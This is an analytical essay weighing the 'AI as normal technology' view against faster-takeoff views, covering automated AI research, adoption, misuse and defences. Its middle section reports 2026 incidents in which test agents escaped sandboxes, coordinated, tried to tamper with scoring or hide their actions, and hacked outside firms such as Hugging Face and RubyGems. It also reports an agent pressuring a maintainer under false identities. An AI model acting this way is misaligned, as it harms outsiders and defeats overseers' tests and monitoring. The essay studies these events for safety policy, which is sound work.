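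The word "intern" fits because AI does best on tasks with a clear measure of success. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a test in which Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In another test, AI systems had to improve small models with further training, and the best systems achieved about half the improvement that human experts had.

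In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, tested work that is harder to score. They took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 only the research question from each paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and money for additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

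They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the AI agents had done all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. They failed at deciding what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent asked other AI systems to review its drafts, but responded to harsh criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, never by starting again with a better idea. When Kirgis's group repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes.

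Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues admit that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the group published its reviews and run records, though it is withholding the detailed records for one paper until that paper is public. It also reports where sceptics were wrong. For example, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted before the experiments that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

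These results may also soon be out of date. Anthropic had restricted the ability of its stronger model, Fable 5, to do advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the best system. The AI reviewers also found many of the flaws that the human experts found. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. The experiment couldn't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as reliable.

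Clark agrees that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but questions whether it needs to. He argues that most AI progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If he is right, AI that can do the engineering might advance the field without much originality, though more slowly than AI that also had good ideas. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research.

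### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI already helps AI research enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. They first estimated the return to research, which corresponds to r, at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both roughly triple each year. At that value, the loop weakens unless each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort.

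Each doubling of efficiency raises AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, by about 4.5 points. For research effort to double over those 4.5 points, each point has to increase it by roughly 15%.

The only evidence on the actual figure is crude. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that a later Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

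They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and different inputs can reverse it. One estimate they cite has efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and the 9% would exceed it. On the other hand, people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey of technical workers, reported gains ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point, below either threshold.

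The average could also hide a recent increase. Suppose AI raised engineers' productivity to 1.4 times its original level over the first eight points, and then to four times the original level over the last eight. Each of the later points would have added about 14%, which is close to the original threshold. The numbers are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues do expect more capable models to contribute more per point. So a loop that has been too weak on average since early 2025 might now be almost strong enough.

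### Whether growth has already jumped

If automated research were already speeding up AI, capability scores should eventually rise faster. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in 2024, at around 15 points a year. But Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research almost two years later, so automated researchers can't have been the main cause of the increase.

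Since then the index has risen steadily. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), a rise of about 16 points a year. Anthropic's measure of automation rose sharply over the summer of 2026, while the best score across the industry stayed close to its earlier trend. Steady growth on this index still means very fast progress, because each point represents a percentage gain in the underlying computing power and efficiency.

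The absence of a jump is somewhat reassuring, but a speedup in research might not be visible yet. On Cunningham's figures, threefold yearly growth in efficiency adds about 7 points a year to the index. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the index would gain about 7 more points a year, or three to four over six months. Two successive versions of Claude differed by one point, and one strong release could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. Developers also need months to turn a research result into a public model, so models released by September largely reflect work from before the summer.

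METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the system can finish half the time. Clark lists horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every 196 days since 2019. Growth accelerated on this measure too, well before AI led much of the research.

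This measure is no longer much help for detecting a new acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. An AI system that could finish a month's work might get the same result as one that could finish three days' work. Anthropic also says that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose about that.

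### If nobody outside notices

AI might automate most AI research without the public seeing much difference. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball compares this to watching racing cars from the pavement. If one car passes at 200 miles an hour and another passes a few minutes later at 300, the difference is enormous to the drivers, but a bystander may notice only that both were fast. Commentators would then call automated research another empty promise. Ball contrasts this with a car that starts to fly, which everyone would notice.

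Ball imagines a laboratory where 800 people look for small gains in efficiency and 200 explore new approaches. Together they make AI 400% more efficient each year. If ten times as many researchers found ten times as many gains, the figure would be 4,000%, but he thinks that unlikely. Human researchers may already be finding most of the practical gains, in which case automation might raise the figure only to 800%, or even 480%. The 200 people exploring new approaches might benefit more, though some of their ideas would need real-world data that automated researchers could not collect.

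If automation brings only a modest speedup, Narayanan and Kapoor's condition still holds, and the case for putting systemic risks first is at its strongest and might even become more urgent. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which people still direct the research, but companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is on this path and warns that it could lead to authoritarian surveillance and manipulation. A government worried about concentrated power would have much to do even if no AI system ever escaped human control.

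A narrow acceleration would make misuse a higher-ranked risk, especially cyberattacks, without making mass unemployment more likely. Whether this put catastrophic risks above systemic ones would depend on how bad such attacks could become, since a wave of ransomware would be terrible but not catastrophic.

If AI progress accelerated broadly, the condition that the ranking depends on would no longer hold, but catastrophic risks wouldn't automatically rank above systemic ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress to worsen both kinds of risk, by leaving less time for safeguards against misaligned AI and by widening the gaps in power between companies and between countries.

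Ball's quiet scenario is the hardest to classify, because from outside it can look the same as the early months of a takeoff. In *AI 2027*, the public sees only part of what OpenBrain has until it is too late to matter. Calm markets and unimpressed commentators would therefore be weak evidence that systemic risks should still come first. Better evidence would come from inside the companies, and some now exists. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flagged around 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated checks, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. The control that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would depend on whether those 50 were the cases that most needed human review.

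## Whether serious harm waits for wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly because firms and institutions take decades to adopt a new technology. But slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on it. A gang can use AI to attack a hospital that doesn't use AI itself. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations while their developers were still testing them.

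### Counting users and counting hours

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Most of them used it occasionally, so it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points if people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI.

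Counting users and counting hours can give opposite answers about which workplace uses AI more. Suppose two offices each have 100 people who work 40 hours a week. In the first, 40 people use AI for one hour a week, which is 1% of the office's hours. In the second, ten people use it all day, which is 10%. A survey would find four times as many users in the first office, but AI has probably changed the second one much more.

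A popular comparison with the personal computer has the same problem. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the personal computer reached only 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology. They think generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the computer did. Their objection makes the comparison unreliable, but it doesn't show that AI spread slowly.

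These figures are two years old, and AI agents have since made hours of use a poorer measure too. In May 2026 Google said that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in model use. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't checked whether the agents copied existing code or released the code or the records of the run. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. A survey would count the person who started the run as one user, possibly with very few hours of use.

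Economic statistics, such as the average growth and low unemployment that Thompson cited, fit gradual diffusion better. He also noted that radiologists' pay was still rising, and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI couldn't do any job from 2022 end to end, not even translation or customer support. That is a strict test, because Chollet's statement would still be true if AI handled nine tenths of a support centre's calls, though the centre might then need far fewer people.

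Anthropic's rapid handover of research work to Claude suggests that AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption, but they employ too few people for this to show up in national statistics. Average growth and low unemployment are therefore good evidence about the economy as a whole, but almost none about a few unusually capable users.

### Which harms need many users

Mass job loss requires thousands of employers to change how they work. Wide adoption is also necessary for a less familiar harm, in which a few models determine who gets a job or a loan. Suppose a widely sold hiring model wrongly rejects a particular applicant, who applies to ten employers chosen at random. If half of all employers use the model, the chance that all ten use it is about 0.1%. If 90% use it, the chance is about 35%. This harm is therefore rare until adoption is very wide, and if Narayanan and Kapoor's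 economic argument is right, society has decades to prevent it.

It is harder to say whether harm from surveillance waits for wide adoption. A single government can decide to adopt it without persuading thousands of firms, but its systems have to reach most of the population through cameras, phones or public offices. Some systemic harms hardly depend on adoption. A few people with automated accounts could fill a country's social media with fabricated news, even if none of their readers used AI.

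| Harm | Who has to use AI | What slow adoption does |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Thousands of employers | Delays it, possibly by decades |
| A few models decide who gets work or credit | Most employers or lenders | Delays it even longer |
| Mass surveillance | One government, with systems that reach most people | Delays it somewhat |
| A flood of fabricated news | A few producers | Very little |
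| A cyberattack on a hospital | One attacker | Doesn't delay it, and may leave the hospital without AI defences |
| An engineered pandemic | One group with a laboratory | Doesn't delay it, though the group still needs materials and skill |
| An AI agent attacks outsiders during a test | One developer | Nothing |

If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the harms at the top of the table will come late, while those at the bottom can come as soon as AI is capable enough. Their strongest economic argument therefore weakens the case for their ranking in the short run. It gives a government a reason to work on misuse first, even if it thinks inequality will eventually do more damage.

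One possible reply from people who rank systemic risks higher is that a harm which takes decades to build up may also take decades to prevent, so a government that waits until unemployment is high will act too late. This is persuasive for concentrated power, because a company that already dominates a market can lobby against laws that would break it up. It is less persuasive for job loss, because governments can pay benefits fairly quickly once they decide to.

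The other reply is that attackers face delays too. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech, and their main obstacle is making money from an attack rather than breaking in. A criminal who has stolen a company's files still has to get someone to pay for them without getting caught, and AI that is better at breaking in wouldn't help much with that. But a hostile state, or a group that only wants to destroy something, doesn't need to get paid. Catastrophic misuse would most likely come from attackers like these, so the reply applies better to ordinary crime than to the catastrophic risks in the ranking.

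### Defences also have to spread

On the normal technology view, the main defences against misuse lie outside the AI model. Against phishing, for example, email providers can filter suspicious messages, browsers can block fake login pages, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access and employers can train their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a 2025 essay that security specialists developed all of these defences over decades to stop human attackers. Strengthening them against AI doesn't require a model that can recognise criminals.

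Some defences can spread quickly. An email provider that improves its filter protects all its customers at once, and they don't have to do anything. Google added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software, and the updated tools found security flaws more effectively than the older methods. When a few companies control the software that everyone uses, a few capable defenders can do as much as a few capable attackers.

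Hospitals have a harder time installing security fixes, because they may have old machines that can't be updated without the manufacturer's approval, and they can't switch off their systems whenever they like. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* describes how companies install fixes in scheduled windows and around quarterly reviews, while attackers often exploit a flaw in the week it becomes public.

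Suppose a hospital installs software fixes every 13 weeks, a flaw becomes public at a random moment, and attackers need a week to exploit it. The hospital is then exposed for about five and a half weeks on average. If AI lets attackers exploit the flaw in one day, the average rises only to a little over six weeks. If the hospital installs fixes weekly instead, the average falls to less than three days, even against the faster attackers. Most of the exposure in this example comes from the hospital's slow patching, though AI could also increase the number of flaws that attackers find.

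Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help with this. In May 2026 they proposed using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and paying outside experts to report flaws in more than technology companies' products. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials and look for gaps in the controls by asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI. Checks on suppliers don't have to wait for wide adoption, because there are far fewer suppliers than hospitals. But one supplier that doesn't check its customers might be enough for an attacker.

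They acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money, early-warning systems and cooperation among many agencies, and they call the American federal government's record on it underwhelming. So the defence they prefer depends on the kind of institutions whose slowness is their main reason for expecting gradual change. They think the alternative, limiting who can obtain powerful models, would be worse. They say such limits would gain a few months at most, and would need ever harsher enforcement because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons.

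### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

The 2025 essay says that risks arise primarily from deployment, not development. In 2026, several AI companies found that agents they were still testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

The best-documented case happened at OpenAI in July. The company had given many agents cybersecurity tasks, each in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it, and expected them to work separately. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, some of the tasks were effectively impossible, and the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. They communicated, divided up the work and in some cases tried to interfere with the scoring or conceal what they had done. Hundreds of them reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to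 find out how OpenAI was grading them.

OpenAI asked outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their August report found that the incident was much bigger than it had first seemed. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that about 1,200 agents had coordinated by leaving tens of thousands of messages on message boards they built themselves.

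The Nation reported that by September, Anthropic had disclosed that its agents hacked four companies, and Meta that its agents hacked one. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki and reached RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. Researchers who studied the RubyGems case said the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal login details, while OpenAI called the agents' actions benign. Independent researchers alleged attacks on more than two dozen other sites, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed these attacks.

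Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked government sites and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during cybersecurity experiments. It also cites an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the incidents affected anyone outside the companies.

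The UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that tests advanced AI systems, had similar trouble in July when it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in the real world, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer, who refused. The institute reported the episode on 4 August and found no resulting harm.

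That is about 8% of runs, but it isn't a failure rate for products people can buy, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the most the agents could do. In October, three American agencies responsible for standards and security published voluntary practices for such "control incidents", aimed mainly at the training and testing of advanced agents.

### Harm before release

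These agents caused harm before they were released, so the slow spread of AI through hospitals and offices had no bearing on what happened to Hugging Face. They also fit the definition of misalignment, because they acted against their developers' intent and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In the September essay they write that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The second admission damages their ranking more. They had argued that firms would control AI mostly out of self-interest, as the more careful self-driving car companies did. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to hack another company and knew more about AI than almost any future customer will. It still failed to use existing control methods, and less expert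 firms may well do worse.

The harm was also far from catastrophic, with no deaths or lasting loss of human control in any of the accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor see the incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Small failures like these give people a chance to respond before large ones happen, and the public reacted fiercely.

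Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, drew almost the opposite conclusion. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". The Nation quotes Cotra as saying that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that future groups of agents will hide their tracks better and that companies could conceal the problem.

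Her percentage is a personal impression that nobody can measure. But she identifies a real weakness in the continuity hypothesis. People can only count the incidents that someone noticed, and clumsy agents are the easiest to notice. If a more careful group had attacked another site that month without being noticed, the public record would look the same. The order of events is not entirely reassuring either, because although OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, its full scale emerged only after outsiders had spent weeks on it, and independent researchers uncovered the RubyGems case.

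On the other hand, the agents left tens of thousands of messages, and the maintainer of a small software project turned one agent away. These ordinary safeguards worked. A takeover would require agents that were much more capable and much better at concealment, and overseers who learned nothing in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the events of 2026. Cotra's worry is about how long agents will remain this clumsy, and we can't determine that from these incidents.

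Many people who work on AI safety saw a failure of alignment, and expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to conceal their reasoning, while many security specialists saw careless companies that had skipped routine precautions. A scholar of technology law, writing in Homeland Security Newswire, agrees with the specialists, arguing that only people can go rogue and that software without stated limits will predictably try every route to its goal.

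Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position. They think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that companies will need to invest in better ones to control more capable agents. They would put additional money into control before alignment. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how AI companies organise themselves, partly to slow those companies down. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up. That is less confident than their earlier view that control doesn't seem particularly hard, and it depends on investment and laws that didn't yet exist.

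### The balance between attack and defence

The 2025 essay argues that powerful AI often helps defenders more than attackers. By September 2026 its authors were less sure. They wrote that advances in agents could plausibly upset this balance, and that agents might soon make widespread attacks possible. They admitted that they had underestimated how fast AI would improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they had given too little weight to its jaggedness, the tendency to be far better at some tasks than at others.

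Hacking suits AI agents much better than medicine does because success in hacking is easy to check. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that cyberattacks have unique properties that let agents carry them out autonomously, and they treat these attacks as an urgent risk. But they reject the idea that the same must soon happen in every dangerous field.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos did more than any other model to change the debate. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic says it expects such capabilities to be widely accessible within months, which would make attacks cheaper, faster and harder to predict, but that defenders have a chance to build an advantage now. Anthropic sells security tools, so it gains if readers feel urgency, but its forecast agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's own estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

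The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, argues that attackers lead for now. Large companies may use the new models to strengthen their systems, but this protection won't reach the many smaller organisations, whose systems will stay unpatched for years. He also thinks that a single improvement in defence can't keep up with attacks that grow exponentially. If the power of attacks doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, which cancels out an eightfold improvement in a company's defences.

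Blank assumes that defenders use traditional tools. If they adopt the same AI models as attackers and keep upgrading them, their capabilities can grow exponentially too, as they did after automated tools for finding flaws spread. Blank hopes that the next generation of AI defences will bring a new equilibrium. Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure than Blank that attackers will gain even a temporary advantage, but they also see hospitals, schools and small government agencies as especially exposed.

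Narayanan and Kapoor compare what may be coming with the Morris worm, a program released by a student in 1988 that spread between computers much faster than anyone could stop it. Computer security improved greatly afterwards, without a ban on powerful computers. That is encouraging about the long run, but few hospitals, banks or power stations depended on the internet in 1988. Almost all of them do now, so similar disorder would do far more harm.

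Evidence from 2026 suggests that serious misuse can arrive before wide adoption. It is less clear whether misuse can become catastrophic that early. A wave of attacks on hospitals and power grids would not cause mass death or a permanent loss of control unless it lasted a long time or set off something worse. Computer security is also a poor guide to engineered pandemics, the danger that worries people most, because a software company can send a repair to every customer overnight and nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. Defences against an engineered pandemic therefore have to be in place before the attack.

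## What proponents of the ranking say would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor revised part of their safety argument in September 2026, after agents had attacked outsiders during tests. They had earlier named some evidence that would count against their view, but not such attacks. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they tried to make predictions that would show "whether or not AI is behaving like normal technology". Narayanan added several more that month in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

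Ordinary news can't change proponents' minds in the same way, because the two camps expect similar things in the near future. For example, both expect the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025.

### Agents that people trust

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra imagined that outsiders could read AI companies' logs, staff surveys and internal trials of how much AI raises productivity. Narayanan said it would be "really strong evidence that would substantially change my views" on much of what they had discussed if these records showed staff rapidly starting to defer to AI in many areas, with AI systems working at the level of a team lead, making purchasing decisions and moving significant amounts of money.

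The other observation would be a product Cotra described, a fairly general-purpose personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights without special preparation and worked well enough that Narayanan would want to use it. He said that would "definitely be a big shift". He recalled that people had expected such assistants within a week of GPT-4's release, but then ran into a series of barriers. Agents were unreliable and expensive, they misread their situation, and attackers could hijack them by hiding instructions in the text they read. He said that overcoming all these barriers within a year or two, even for one application, would "significantly change my evaluation".

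A company could meet Narayanan's condition about deference without selling an assistant, and an assistant could meet the other condition without controlling a company's money.

The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads comes closest to meeting the condition about deference. But people supervised that work, and Anthropic's index covers research, not purchasing. Supervised work can still amount to deference in practice, because when people read only a tiny fraction of the records that automated monitors flag, AI systems in effect decide which problems people see. The condition therefore looks partly met in research. Outsiders can't tell whether it is met for money and management, because nobody has given them the access that Cotra imagined.

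A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that widespread deference to AI by chief executives wouldn't necessarily show that anyone had built a general agent, because they might leave many decisions "to AI" while using many different systems, each good at one narrow thing. But Cotra had asked how suddenly AI's effects might reach the rest of the world, and a company run by fifty narrow systems could change just as abruptly as one run by a single general system.

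Narayanan's own measurements suggest that the condition about the assistant hadn't been met by mid-2026. He reported in his July keynote that his group had tested agents built on about two years' worth of models from three leading companies. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. The group combined ten to twelve measures of reliability, covering whether an agent gives the same result each time, still works after small changes in its surroundings, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that people can undo.

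One example from the keynote is an agent with 70% accuracy. It might succeed every time on 70% of tasks and never on the rest, in which case a company can use it for the tasks it handles. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case nobody can safely leave it unsupervised on any of them. Standard tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan argued that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, automated or fit for high-stakes work, but only two of the three at once.

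His group designed these measures, and a sceptic might suspect that they favour his view. But an opponent could easily meet the condition. In the conversation with Cotra, he said he would find it "super convincing" if a small engineering team made an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

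In the Asterisk statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who accept that AI may still fail at such errands in 2029, said the flaws would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. A good assistant in 2027 would therefore be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but if none existed by 2029, Kokotajlo's group would have little reason to change its view.

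### Would companies skip the assistant?

Cotra doubted that this warning would come in time. She expected companies to use their AI mainly for research on AI and computer chips, and to release just enough products to keep investors interested. A good personal assistant is hard to build today and would be much easier after AI had rapidly improved itself, so companies have a reason to wait. If they did, the public might encounter highly capable general agents without having had years of weaker ones to prepare.

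Narayanan called this a fair concern but thought it unlikely, because he believes AI systems have to learn much of what they need in real use. He also thought companies had put more effort into products than they had hoped to. The September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology supports him with the example of GPT-5. OpenAI's main aim with that release was to make ChatGPT easier to use, and it was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they worked with farmers on advice about pesticides.

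But companies can sell products and automate their own research at the same time, and by 2026 they were doing both. Cotra's worry applies if AI improves faster inside the laboratory than the products reveal, even if companies aren't secretive and do sell products. Someone who relied on the assistant as the sole warning could then mistake a delay for good news. Narayanan and Cotra agreed that the remedy is to make companies disclose how they use AI internally.

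This dispute depends on how well skills transfer. Cotra suspected that AI might practise on games, computer code and simulations, and then need only a little real experience to do a lawyer's job. In her example, ten million attempts at video games cut the real-world data needed from ten million examples to 10,000. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against the idea that the outside world limits how fast AI advances. He thought the most convincing experiment would be to develop any real-world skill entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or interviewing a client and drafting an effective legal complaint.

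He would also consider it fairly strong evidence if an AI system became fluent in a language from a phrasebook alone and researchers knew the language wasn't in its training data. Cotra had read a study of this kind and found it unsatisfying because the model never became fluent. Such experiments are hard for outsiders to run because companies don't disclose their training data, and nobody can be sure that the model is learning something new.

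His favourite test is to play rock-paper-scissors with a chatbot and let it go first. He wins every time, and when he asked one model why he was so good, it suggested that he must be able to read robot minds. It didn't understand that typing in turns differs from moving at the same time. He would change his view if experiments showed that better reasoning could make up for this poor grasp of context. Developers could fix this particular mistake with a little extra training, so a model passing the test would be very little evidence that its grasp of context had improved more generally.

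### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest predictions in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay are that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They chose these skills because they think chance leaves AI little room to do better than the best people.

Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event truly has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 60% averages 0.22. Nobody can average below 0.21 on this event, so an excellent forecaster and a decent one differ by only 0.01.

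Such small differences make tournaments a noisy test. Suppose a contest has 50 questions, each about an event with a 70% chance, and one entrant always says 70% while another always says 60%. The worse forecaster will win about one time in five. An AI's victory in a single tournament, such as the Metaculus Cup, is therefore weak evidence of superior skill. Separating the two entrants with confidence would take several hundred such questions.

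Even if AI clearly and repeatedly won forecasting tournaments, that might not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because most entrants compete alone, while the prediction compares AI with trained teams that have tools. Their reply to Alexander, that better data and AI tools will improve people too, is sensible but makes the prediction harder to refute. If a team's "simple automated tools" may include the AI system it competes with, the team can always match that system by copying its answers. A fair test would have to specify in advance which tools the team may use and how big a gap counts as meaningful. The essay specifies neither, and notes only that people's poor sense of how confident to be is a well-known weakness that may deserve some allowance.

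Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the evidence on AI persuasion that existed in 2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) had models talk to volunteers. Some tests only asked the volunteers whether they believed a claim at the end, while others involved a small sacrifice, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such tests don't show whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. Phuong's group had itself warned that it was measuring what a model can do, not conducting a social science experiment.

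*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, provides stronger evidence. It found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

The result meets part of the condition. Debate champions and professional canvassers are trained humans, and nearly three times as effective is a meaningful margin. But donating to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this objection in print 14 months earlier, so they didn't invent it to dismiss the result.

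The result should still reduce their confidence. They predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than people because people were already near the limit, but at least in fundraising, professionals turned out to be far from it. It would be odd if AI could do much better than people at getting donations but hardly better at getting passwords. The advantage might come partly from patience, which the essay lists as another minor human weakness that may deserve some allowance. But fraud does the same harm whether the victims were fooled by patience or eloquence.

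Nobody can ethically test whether AI can talk volunteers into serious harm, but a milder test is possible. Researchers could give each volunteer £20 and a secret code, and tell them they will lose the money if they reveal the code. Half the volunteers would talk to an AI system and half to an experienced professional. If AI obtained many more codes, the prediction would be much harder to defend.

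This prediction bears directly on the ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the control problem would be more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". Most of the controls they favour leave a person in charge at some point. In the example of an AI agent that pays a hospital's suppliers, a daily spending limit protects the hospital only if the agent can't persuade the finance director to raise it.

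### Measures without thresholds

Narayanan and Kapoor also called the adoption rate of new AI applications "a key metric to track", because regulators could fail to keep up with very rapid adoption. Besides hours of use, they want to know whether AI assists or replaces people and how much is at stake. They don't say how fast adoption would have to be, or what other findings it would take, to prove them wrong.

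Software engineering is the closest thing to a test. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan acknowledged that programmers had adopted coding agents particularly quickly, but he still judged the evidence very consistent with his framework. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and correcting the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. AI speeds up only the second part, which was perhaps a third of the work. Even if AI did that part instantly, engineers would finish a project only 1.5 times as fast. He added that the other two parts might be growing.

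This is a good argument against expecting mass unemployment among programmers, but the essay called adoption a key metric because it affects whether regulators would have time to act. Coding agents could spread too fast for regulators to respond even if every programmer kept their job, for instance if companies released large amounts of software that nobody had checked properly.

Narayanan came closest to describing a limit when discussing cybersecurity. Cotra asked him whether there was any level of AI capability that humanity would be better off not reaching, at least until it had taken precautions. He said he would be convinced there was if the balance shifted towards attackers as AI became more capable. Defenders then couldn't make as much use of the new abilities as attackers could, "so maybe we should consider where to apply the brakes". In April 2025 he saw no evidence of this in any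 field. By September 2026 he and Kapoor were less sure that the balance would hold.

Nobody regularly measures the balance between attack and defence. Counting attacks isn't enough, because AI might also prevent attacks that nobody hears about. Narayanan wanted contests in which automated attackers face automated defenders. He praised the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran for two years, ending in 2016. Defences had to respond within seconds instead of days, and each system had to keep a complex set of programs secure by itself. As far as he knew, DARPA had never repeated it. Without such contests, he could change his mind only on the basis of scattered incidents, which each side can interpret in its own way.

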